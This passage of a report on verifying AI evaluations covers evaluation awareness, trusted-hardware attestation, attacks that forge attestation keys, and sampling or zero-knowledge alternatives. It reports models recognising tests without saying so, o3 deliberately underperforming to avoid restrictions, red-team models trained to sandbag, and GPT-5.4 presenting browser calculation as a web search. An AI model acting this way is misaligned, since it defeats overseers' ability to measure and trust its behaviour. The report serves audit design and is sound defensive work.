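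Newer models may recognise tests more often and mention it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which they mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A complete transcript of an evaluation could therefore contain no sign that the model had recognised it as a test.

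Heidari and colleagues found a signal inside each of six open models that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. Given a random prompt of each kind, the signal at the best layer ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no remark about a test, and the signal's strength barely predicted which answers did. An auditor with access to activations in a TEE could measure such a signal, but 70% is too low for the auditor to decide which individual answers to discount.

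It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which stated awareness had little effect on open models' behaviour, and another in which it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In a third, models scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, even though the models never mentioned a test.

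Experiments that suppress a model's internal signal of being tested are hard to interpret. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had kept the model honest, but the suppression may also have partly removed its tendency to refuse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the same neurons contribute to both awareness and refusals. In the open model QwQ-32B, suppressing these neurons reduced refusals even in answers that never mentioned a test, and mentions of a test explained only 4–10% of the drop.

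In most of these studies, awareness of being tested either has little effect or makes a model look safer, so the shop should expect the live failure rate to be at least as high as the tested one. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator drew a stronger conclusion and declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Models that hold back

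Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, means a model scores lower than it could because a low score serves some purpose. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where developers apply stricter safeguards if a model scores high.

The 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI included a test for deliberate underperformance. The model answers questions and learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment or lead its developers to remove the ability. Nobody gives the model a goal or tells it to care about deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3 took the misaligned action in 1.7% of runs at the end of its ability training and in 10.8% after the rest of its training. In a control version, scoring below the same threshold would block deployment instead. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during ability training only in the version where a high score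 would block deployment, so the increase seems to depend on the consequences of the score and not just on the mention of an evaluation.

A developer can also make a model underperform on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may train models to defeat tests of dangerous abilities. It describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team tried to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Some of the models did so under certain conditions, while the others were decoys that kept their full performance but were meant to confuse the blue team.

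Attestable Audits relies on comparing the hash in the audit with the hash in each answer. This comparison cannot catch a model that underperforms whenever it detects a test, because the seller uses the same file for the audit and the answers, and the hashes match. A seller who tests a quantized copy needs two files, and their hashes differ.

### Would identical environments help?

One possible remedy is to run the test and the service in identical attested environments, with the same software image, system prompt and tools. The agent then could not recognise the test from a missing network connection or an unusual directory name.

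OpenAI has measured how much such mismatches can distort results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how researchers removed the last answer from past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write a new one, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they compared the predicted rates with those in real use. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

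The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and suspect in particular that the simulation generated answers with different software. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly. Attestation is well suited to detecting such a mismatch, because the hashes of the two pipelines would have differed.

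Running an evaluation on a machine identical to the one used in deployment helps less against evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier runs and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests. In its reasoning, it mainly cited the format of the task, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. These clues would still be present on an identical machine. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is.

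The shop's best option is probably to both attest the environment and make the tasks realistic. The harness could run outside the agent's confidential virtual machine and send forged receipts through the same connection that customers use. The agent's software would then have the same measurement in testing and in real use, and nothing inside the machine would identify the test. An auditor could insert the forgeries into real past conversations, but these contain customers' data, so the auditor should do this in a TEE too.

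Payments are harder to disguise because a test refund must not move real money. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with coding agents, whose tools can alter live systems. It had one language model imitate the tools' responses and another try to tell the real run from the simulated one. At first, the second model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original run, the project's files, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. For the refund agent, the statement would need a separate hash of the simulated payment service, so that the shop knows which tool was not real.

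Replaying ordinary traffic also can't reliably measure rare behaviours, however realistic the replay is. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Tests written to provoke rare failures can find some of them, but models recognise these tests most easily.

### Twelve failures in 500 prompts

Even a perfect test covers only a sample of what the agent will face. The Cambridge prototype's 2.4% of toxic responses amounts to 12 failures in 500 prompts. With another 500 prompts of the same kind, the number would probably be different. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

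(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.024 and n = 500, the result is 0.0276 ± 0.0138, so the true rate plausibly lies between about 1.4% and 4.1%. Two models that score 2% and 3% on this test may be equally good.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those the agent will get in use. If the auditor made 500 forged receipts by changing the date on ten originals, the real uncertainty would be much larger. The rate also describes an average customer, whereas a fraudster can keep trying. If each new kind of forgery has a 2.4% chance of success, a fraudster who tries 100 kinds has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

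A score of zero needs a confidence interval too. OpenAI says in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. That is a large improvement for any reasonable number of runs. But zero failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%. An attested statement should therefore include the number of runs as well as the percentage.

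### Audits that nobody hears about

A seller can also use chance deliberately. Suppose the refund agent really fails 2.4% of the time and an audit uses 100 prompts. The probability of a clean result is

0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09

or 9%. If the seller commissions 20 such audits with fresh prompts, the probability of at least one clean result is

1 − (1 − 0.088)²⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84%. The seller publishes the clean one and keeps quiet about the other 19. Its signature is valid, its hashes match those of the agent in service, and the score is correct for those 100 prompts. The shop would reach a very different conclusion from all 20 audits. Together they would contain about 48 failures in 2,000 prompts, which gives an interval of 1.8% to 3.2%.

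Longer audits make this trick harder. With 500 prompts, the chance of a clean result falls to about 1 in 190,000. But a transparency log that receives only finished scores does not stop it, because whoever controls the host can shut the enclave down or block the message when the result looks bad. The log has to record each audit when it starts:

1. Before decrypting the test, the enclave sends the log an opening entry with the hashes of the weights, configuration, harness, test and scoring rule, the number of prompts, and a deadline.
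2. The log returns a signed receipt. The enclave begins only after checking it.
3. At the end, the enclave signs the score together with the receipt and sends both to the log.
4. If no score arrives by the deadline, readers count the audit as unfinished, and the seller has to explain why.

One unfinished audit proves little, because machines crash, but 19 unfinished audits next to a single perfect score would be hard to explain. The shop also needs a way to find all the entries for one agent. A seller could change one unimportant bit in the weights before every audit, so that the weights would have a different hash each time and the 20 entries would look like tests of 20 models. The opening entry should therefore also name the seller and the product and carry the seller's signature.

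If the test is public, a seller can still practise on it in private, as they could with an open-source guardrail, and start an official audit only once the agent passes. Keeping the test secret prevents this, as long as the auditor releases the questions only to an enclave with a valid receipt.

Evaluators can also face restrictions on publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. An opening entry in a public log would at least have let outsiders know that an evaluation had taken place.

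Committing to a plan in advance can also lead researchers to report unwelcome results that they could otherwise easily leave out. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before checking their predictions for GPT-5.4. One was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. They reported that the data did not support this hypothesis. They also disclosed that the predictions included a software update made after the model's release. A log entry with the software's hash would have let outsiders verify when the researchers finalised their method.

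### Changes after the test

An agent's memory, prompts, tools and retrieved content keep changing after deployment. If every change voids the score, no agent with a memory will have a valid score for more than a few minutes. But if the score stays valid whatever changes, the seller can replace the agent piece by piece and keep the score.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, while a seller could reword half of a system prompt with no noticeable effect. A better approach is to decide before the test which changes could plausibly affect the claim the customer relies on. For the claim that the refund agent does not pay out on forged receipts, the rules might look like this:

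| Change after the test | What the hashes reveal | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, adapter or tokenizer | A mismatch | Void |
| New tool or wider permissions | A mismatch in the configuration | Void |
| Lower limit on refunds | A mismatch in the configuration | Still valid, if measured software enforces the limit |
| Edited system prompt | A mismatch in the configuration | Suspended until the agent passes a new sample |
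| New notes in memory | A mismatch after every note, if the configuration includes memory | Valid within limits that the test covered |
| New web pages or customer messages | Nothing, unless the software hashes each input | Valid, if the test included hostile content |
| Outside company changes a tool it hosts | Nothing | Valid until an expiry date |
| New kinds of fraud | Nothing | Valid until an expiry date |

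Restricting an agent isn't always safe. A lower refund limit can only reduce the damage, but an agent that loses access to the order database may start approving receipts it can no longer check.

Memory needs the most care because the agent changes it without anyone's approval. The auditor could test the agent with an empty memory, a typical one, and one in which an earlier customer has planted a false rule about refunds. The measured software would then enforce the test conditions, for example by limiting the memory's size and clearing it after a set number of conversations. The score would thus cover a range of configurations, and the statement would contain a hash of the rules that define the range.

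The last two rows need an expiry date because they can go out of date without any change on the seller's machine. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between models. They caution that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so they can't attribute the variation to users alone. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the first week did not reliably predict the rate in later weeks, even though the model's name stayed the same.

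When a change suspends a score, a shorter test may be enough to restore it. The test's length depends on how large an increase in failures the shop wants to detect. If an edited prompt raised the failure rate from near zero to 2.4%, a sample of 124 forged receipts would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. To detect a rise to 0.6% with the same probability, the seller would need about 500 receipts, as many as in the original test. The auditor should draw new receipts each time, because a seller who can keep editing the prompt until the same 124 receipts pass will end up with a prompt that suits those receipts.

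## When the hardware's signature cannot be trusted

New receipts, expiry dates and a log of every audit do not protect against a seller who can forge the chip's signature. A customer trusts an attestation report because the signing key should exist only inside a genuine processor. In autumn 2025, university researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000.

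### What a seller could do with an extracted key

Suppose the refund agent's seller extracts the signing key from a server it owns. The seller then answers the shop from an ordinary computer, which has no protected memory and runs a cheaper model. When the shop sends a nonce, the seller's software makes up a report and signs it with the key.

| What the shop checks | Why the forged report passes |
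|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | The key is genuine, and Intel certified it |
| Nonce | The seller copies it from the shop's request |
| Software image | The seller fills in the approved measurements, which are public |
| Connection's public key | The seller enters the hash of its own computer's key |
| Weights and configuration | The seller copies the hashes from the March test |
| Score and recorded actions | The seller writes whatever it likes |

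The hash functions still work, but the seller now chooses which hashes to sign. Every check succeeds, but the shop learns nothing about the operating system, the model, the score or the actions. The formal proof for PAL\*M excludes physical attacks, so it does not cover this case.

A seller who can forge attestation reports could also learn secrets. In Attestable Audits, the auditor encrypts the test questions to a public key from the enclave's report. If the seller forged that report, the seller has the matching private key and can read the questions. A key service that releases model weights to attested loaders would also release them to a forger.

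A seller with one extracted key can forge attestations for any number of computers. The seller may also be able to backdate test results, for example by using a key obtained in August to sign a result dated March. A transparency log limits such backdating, unless the seller already had the key in March.

### Three attacks through the memory

The three attacks of 2025 all used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the way server processors encrypt memory. Until the encryption key changes, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

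Intel's earlier protection for desktop computers varied the encryption with every write. In *TEE.fail*, a short paper on their own attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain that Intel gave this up to increase the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Attested inference with a large language model needed the larger memory, because the model would not fit into 512 MB, but giving up the varying encryption made these attacks possible.

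| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | Georgia Tech, Purdue University |
| Announced in 2025 | 30 September | 30 September | 28 October |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Systems attacked | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory |
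| Main result | Access to protected memory | Forged SGX reports | Forged SGX and TDX reports |

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which made the attacks seem feasible only for well-funded laboratories. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy.

All three attacks need physical access to the server. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM needs limited access, which could come through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that it leaves no trace. Battering RAM also defeats the firmware defences introduced after BadRAM, a 2024 attack, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk abstract. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A server's owner already has both physical access and kernel control,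 while an intruder would have to gain them.

Chuang and colleagues could use the key from one machine to sign any SGX or TDX report. The machine had Intel's status "UpToDate", so a customer who insisted on the latest patches would still have accepted the forgeries. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer whose company uses TEEs, describes a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at this level, Intel's highest. It also describes how the WireTap researchers joined a blockchain's test network with a forged report and received a secret that the network gives only to attested members.

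Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, which shows that the machine failed to protect secret data, but they do not claim to have forged AMD's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on an older generation of AMD server chips that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation key.

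### A genuine GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues forged a TDX report, presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, and ran the workload without any TEE protection. The combination passed NVIDIA's attestation, so they did not need to extract a key from a GPU.

The GPU was genuine but was not doing the work. If the processor's report is forged, the program that should check the GPU from inside the virtual machine may never have run. As with a relayed report, the customer then cannot be sure which GPU the server uses.

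The attack broke the TDX guarantees of every application that relied on Phala's dstack. Chuang and colleagues attacked two applications, one of which was a front end for a language model. Cove's developers also ran their confidential benchmark on dstack. A seller who ran that benchmark on its own server could have forged the result, even though the benchmark itself was not at fault.

### What Intel and AMD replied

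Intel considers Battering RAM and WireTap out of scope. It cites a 2021 publication, which stated that this type of memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed memory. Intel therefore does not plan to list either attack in the public register of vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors, which provides additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

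Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors and still treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and announces no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* also says that a fix requires new hardware, so processors already in use will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

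The replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but they are narrower than Intel's promise that TDX customers need not trust a cloud's operators. In its reply to the researchers, Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platform they trust is physically protected, which for the shop means finding out who can open the server.

### Where the server stands and who owns it

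Attestation is still good evidence when the seller rents a server from a large cloud company. To extract that server's key, the seller would have to get past guards and biometric locks or recruit an employee, then attach the equipment to a machine in service. The cloud company itself has little reason to help a customer forge receipts to cheat in a test.

Instead of attacking the rented server, the seller can buy one with a similar processor, extract the key in its own office and claim that the reports come from the cloud. A standard TDX report does not show where the server is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on their own TDX server and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google. Google was reportedly working on a signed link between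 the report and its cloud when the post appeared.

The prototypes of Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail ran on Amazon's Nitro, which avoids this problem because Amazon signs every report itself, so a seller can't produce one on its own hardware. However, the post says that Nitro does not encrypt memory, so users depend entirely on Amazon and its staff.

Since the attacks, several operators have added checks on where a machine is:

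- With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the processor goes through a factory reset, it gets a new identifier and old endorsements lapse. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when the post appeared.
- Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm that a provider has a particular machine. This is slow, because they have to check every processor separately.
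- Some services accept only processors on a list of machines in secure places. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute could serve a similar purpose.

*TEE Anchor* also proposes that organisations endorse TEEs. These measures work against an outsider with a stolen key if the endorsement covers the processor the customer is talking to. They fail when the organisation signing the endorsement wants to deceive the customer. For example, the shop cannot rely on the seller's statement that the server is safely inside a building the seller owns.

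The same difficulty affects audits of large AI developers, some of which run their own data centres. In the double-blind pilot of August 2026, Google owned both the model and the cloud. The evaluators could have avoided trusting Google as the host by asking to run the test in a building that a neutral company controls, but Google would then have had to trust that company not to extract its weights.

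### MIRI's fellowship assessment

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers the hardest version of this problem, a treaty in which rival states must show that their data centres follow agreed rules. Gloria Z wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are the author's own. The inspected state would have the chips, the money and years to experiment, and Gloria Z calls extracting keys through the memory connection relatively easy in that setting.

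Even unbroken attestation covers only one virtual machine, and the same host can start a second one that nobody reports. Gloria Z gives a rough example with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverts 1% of them, the hidden GPUs together perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit for training in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 100 days. A refund agent's seller could likewise run an attested agent for inspectors and another for ordinary customers, although a customer's own check would expose this as long as the signatures are genuine.

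Gloria Z nevertheless thinks most of the security problems are fixable. Companies that want to sell private AI services have a commercial reason to find and repair faults that a treaty's inspectors would also care about. That argument is convincing for software but weaker for physical attacks, because both chip makers have declined to treat such attacks as faults and a commercial customer rarely faces an opponent as determined as a state.

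### Trust in a few chip makers

Gloria Z's most serious objection is that, unless outsiders can inspect the hardware, TEEs have only moved trust from the operator to the chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA generate or certify the keys in their own chips, and anyone who can certify a key can, in principle, produce valid reports for any software without having a chip at all. This objection would remain even if nobody could open a processor.

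A company that certifies keys could refuse to certify those in another company's chips, or revoke the keys of a country under sanctions, and evidence from those machines would then fail every customer's check. All three companies are American, and Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on makers from one country. The post on permissionless TEEs suggests that Intel and AMD keep root key material that a government could secretly demand. The post calls this speculative and offers no evidence, but the companies' customers cannot rule it out.

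The shop can probably accept this risk, because Intel has nothing to gain from helping a refund agent. Requiring reports from two independent makers, as Apple's service on Google Cloud does, would also make forgery harder. For rival governments, Gloria Z recommends open chip designs that anyone can inspect. Some products already use open designs from projects such as OpenTitan, but the factories and supply chains remain hard to inspect.

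*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of MIRI's technical governance team, instead recommends that researchers stop prioritising chips that two rival states can both trust. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried to build such electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The two authors agree that today's chips are not good enough for a treaty, but disagree about whether hardware inspection can improve in time.

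### Recording traffic and rerunning a sample

Cankaya's alternative is to repeat the model's calculation instead of relying on a signature from the original machine. Somebody with the same weights and inputs can rerun the model and compare its answer with the original. This requires a record of what the machine received and sent that does not depend on the operator's honesty.

Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would supply that record. Stock exchanges and network security teams already use them. In Cankaya's design, they surround a group of servers so that all traffic with the outside passes through a tap, and the checks work as follows:

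1. The tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it. It sends the hashes to the inspector and the operator at the same time.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each part contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator enters the matching traffic and the model into a sealed room in its own data centre. If it can't supply traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check.
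5. At least three groups of computers rerun the calculation. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. If all three agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides, and nothing else.

The inspector never sees the prompts or the weights. The fast processors that rerun the model don't have to be trustworthy, because a small trusted device sends them only the inputs and withholds the recorded answer, so a rigged processor can't copy it.

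This design still needs physical security. Guards must make sure that nobody adds a cable that bypasses the tap, and sensors must watch for data leaving by radio or through the power lines. But splitters and cables are much easier to inspect than processors. Cankaya hopes to keep the system's cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%, but the system has not been built. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

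The auditor could rerun the refund agent's recorded conversations with weights 7c1e, using the recorded database results as inputs. A match would show that this model wrote the replies.

### Why two honest machines can disagree

A rerun on another machine often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs divide long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and how many customers' requests the server handles together.

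Most such differences are too small to change the text. But occasionally two next words have almost equal scores, and a rounding difference changes which one is chosen. The rest of the answer then continues from a different word, and a comparison of the two texts fails even though nobody cheated.

Cankaya describes methods that either tolerate the differences or eliminate them. DiFR, from 2025, tolerates them. The auditor runs the whole recorded answer through the claimed model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and uses a statistical test to check whether that model could have produced it. Because the auditor has the actual weights, the test is also sensitive enough to check the model's quantization, which Cai and colleagues could not do from the answers alone.

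Any tolerance leaves some room to cheat, because an operator could send hidden information out of the data centre by choosing among several plausible words. Another 2025 method, designed to detect the theft of model weights, calculates an upper limit on how much information could escape this way.

Exact methods reproduce every rounding step. Verde, also from 2025, fixes the order of operations and uses 32-bit arithmetic, so that several types of NVIDIA GPU give identical results. In a 2026 paper, Cankaya leaves the operator's calculation almost unchanged and has the auditor imitate its rounding on different hardware. To do this, the auditor needs a record of the hardware type, the exact weights, the division of work among processors, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch, which is the only item that changes while the model is running. If the model picks words at random,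 the auditor also needs the random seed. Cankaya has shown that this works on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with software that is not yet optimised for speed.

### How many answers to check

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated audits. If 1% of all outputs are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random will find at least one false output with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Those 300 checks are about as informative for a billion outputs as for a million. If only 0.1% of outputs are false, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to have the same probability of finding one.

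This assumes that every check of a false output catches it. If a tolerant method misses half of them, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of catching at least one when 1% of outputs are false. Harmless technical errors can also cause false alarms. If they make one honest output in 1,000 fail to match, about 26% of audits with 300 checks will include at least one mismatch even when every output is honest. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand how they will investigate a mismatch, or a cheater can blame every one on faulty equipment.

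Random checks are much better at detecting widespread cheating than a single altered answer. Suppose the refund agent paid out on 12 of the 500 forged receipts, and the seller changed those 12 answers in the record. An auditor who reruns 110 of the 500 has a 95% chance of choosing at least one altered answer. If the seller changed only one answer, the auditor would have to rerun 475 for the same chance, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole test.

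### Proof without a second machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a calculation is correct without revealing all of its inputs. Cankaya writes the claim as

C(x, w) = y

For the refund agent, C is the model's calculation, x the customer's message, y the reply and w the secret weights. The seller first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the seller from changing them later. The seller's software expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The shop can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the seller used another model or altered the reply, it would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

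South and colleagues proposed such proofs for evaluations in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A developer publishes a score along with a proof that a model with fixed secret weights achieved it on a given dataset. The reader no longer has to trust a chip, its maker or the owner of the building. Some types of proof require everyone to trust a one-time setup procedure, and somebody still has to check that the equations describe the right model and test.

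The drawback is the amount of computation a proof needs. Cankaya cites ZKML, an early system that needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for one calculation with an 81-million-parameter model. zkLLM, published in 2024, proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single A100 GPU. If the time per token stayed the same for longer texts, the refund agent's test of 10 million tokens would take about 45 days on that GPU. A random sample of 110 trials would take 10 days. Newer systems may be faster, but in June 2026 Gloria Z still described the slowdown as several orders of magnitude.

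Sampling makes these times less of an obstacle for a large operator. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, of which 100 only produce proofs, at zkLLM's speed. Those 100 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as long, or about 2.2 hours. That estimate extrapolates far beyond 13 billion parameters, the largest model size at which anyone has measured the trend.

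These proofs also work on whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the model in the proof differs slightly from the one in service. For the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528. Attestable Audits has the same kind of quantization gap, but the gap here is very small. An exact match would require the proof to reproduce the GPU's rounding, and nobody has yet shown how to do that with a reasonable amount of computation.

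Zero-knowledge proofs protect the seller's secrets better than the auditor's. Whoever produces the proof needs all the inputs, so the seller has to see the test questions. The auditor can withhold the questions until the seller has committed to its weights, which prevents the seller from training on them for this test, but the questions are no longer secret afterwards. Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, which many developers would rather hide.

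### Comparing the three methods

| | Attestation | Rerunning a sample | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer has to trust | The chip maker, whoever holds the server, and the measured software | The taps, the guards, and the customer's own computers for the rerun | The cryptography and the software that writes and checks the proof |
| Cost | 6.7% more running time in Pour Demain's test | One rerun for each sampled answer, plus taps and guards | 803 seconds on one GPU for 2,048 tokens, at 2024 speeds |
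| Secrecy | Hides weights, questions and prompts while the chip's protection holds | Weights, questions and prompts enter a sealed room, and only a verdict leaves | Hides the weights, but the seller reads the questions and prompts |
| Largest model in a published demonstration | About 744 billion parameters | 4 billion, for exact reruns | 13 billion |

Of the three methods, only attestation is practical today for every answer from a large model, but it is also the easiest for a server's owner to defeat. The shop could use attestation for every refund and have an auditor rerun a random sample of the recorded conversations. A seller with an extracted key could still forge each report, but if it had served a cheaper model, the sampled replies would not match those the auditor got from the weights the seller claimed to have used. The auditor needs the real weights and a record that the seller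 cannot edit, and the seller must not know in advance which conversations the auditor will choose.
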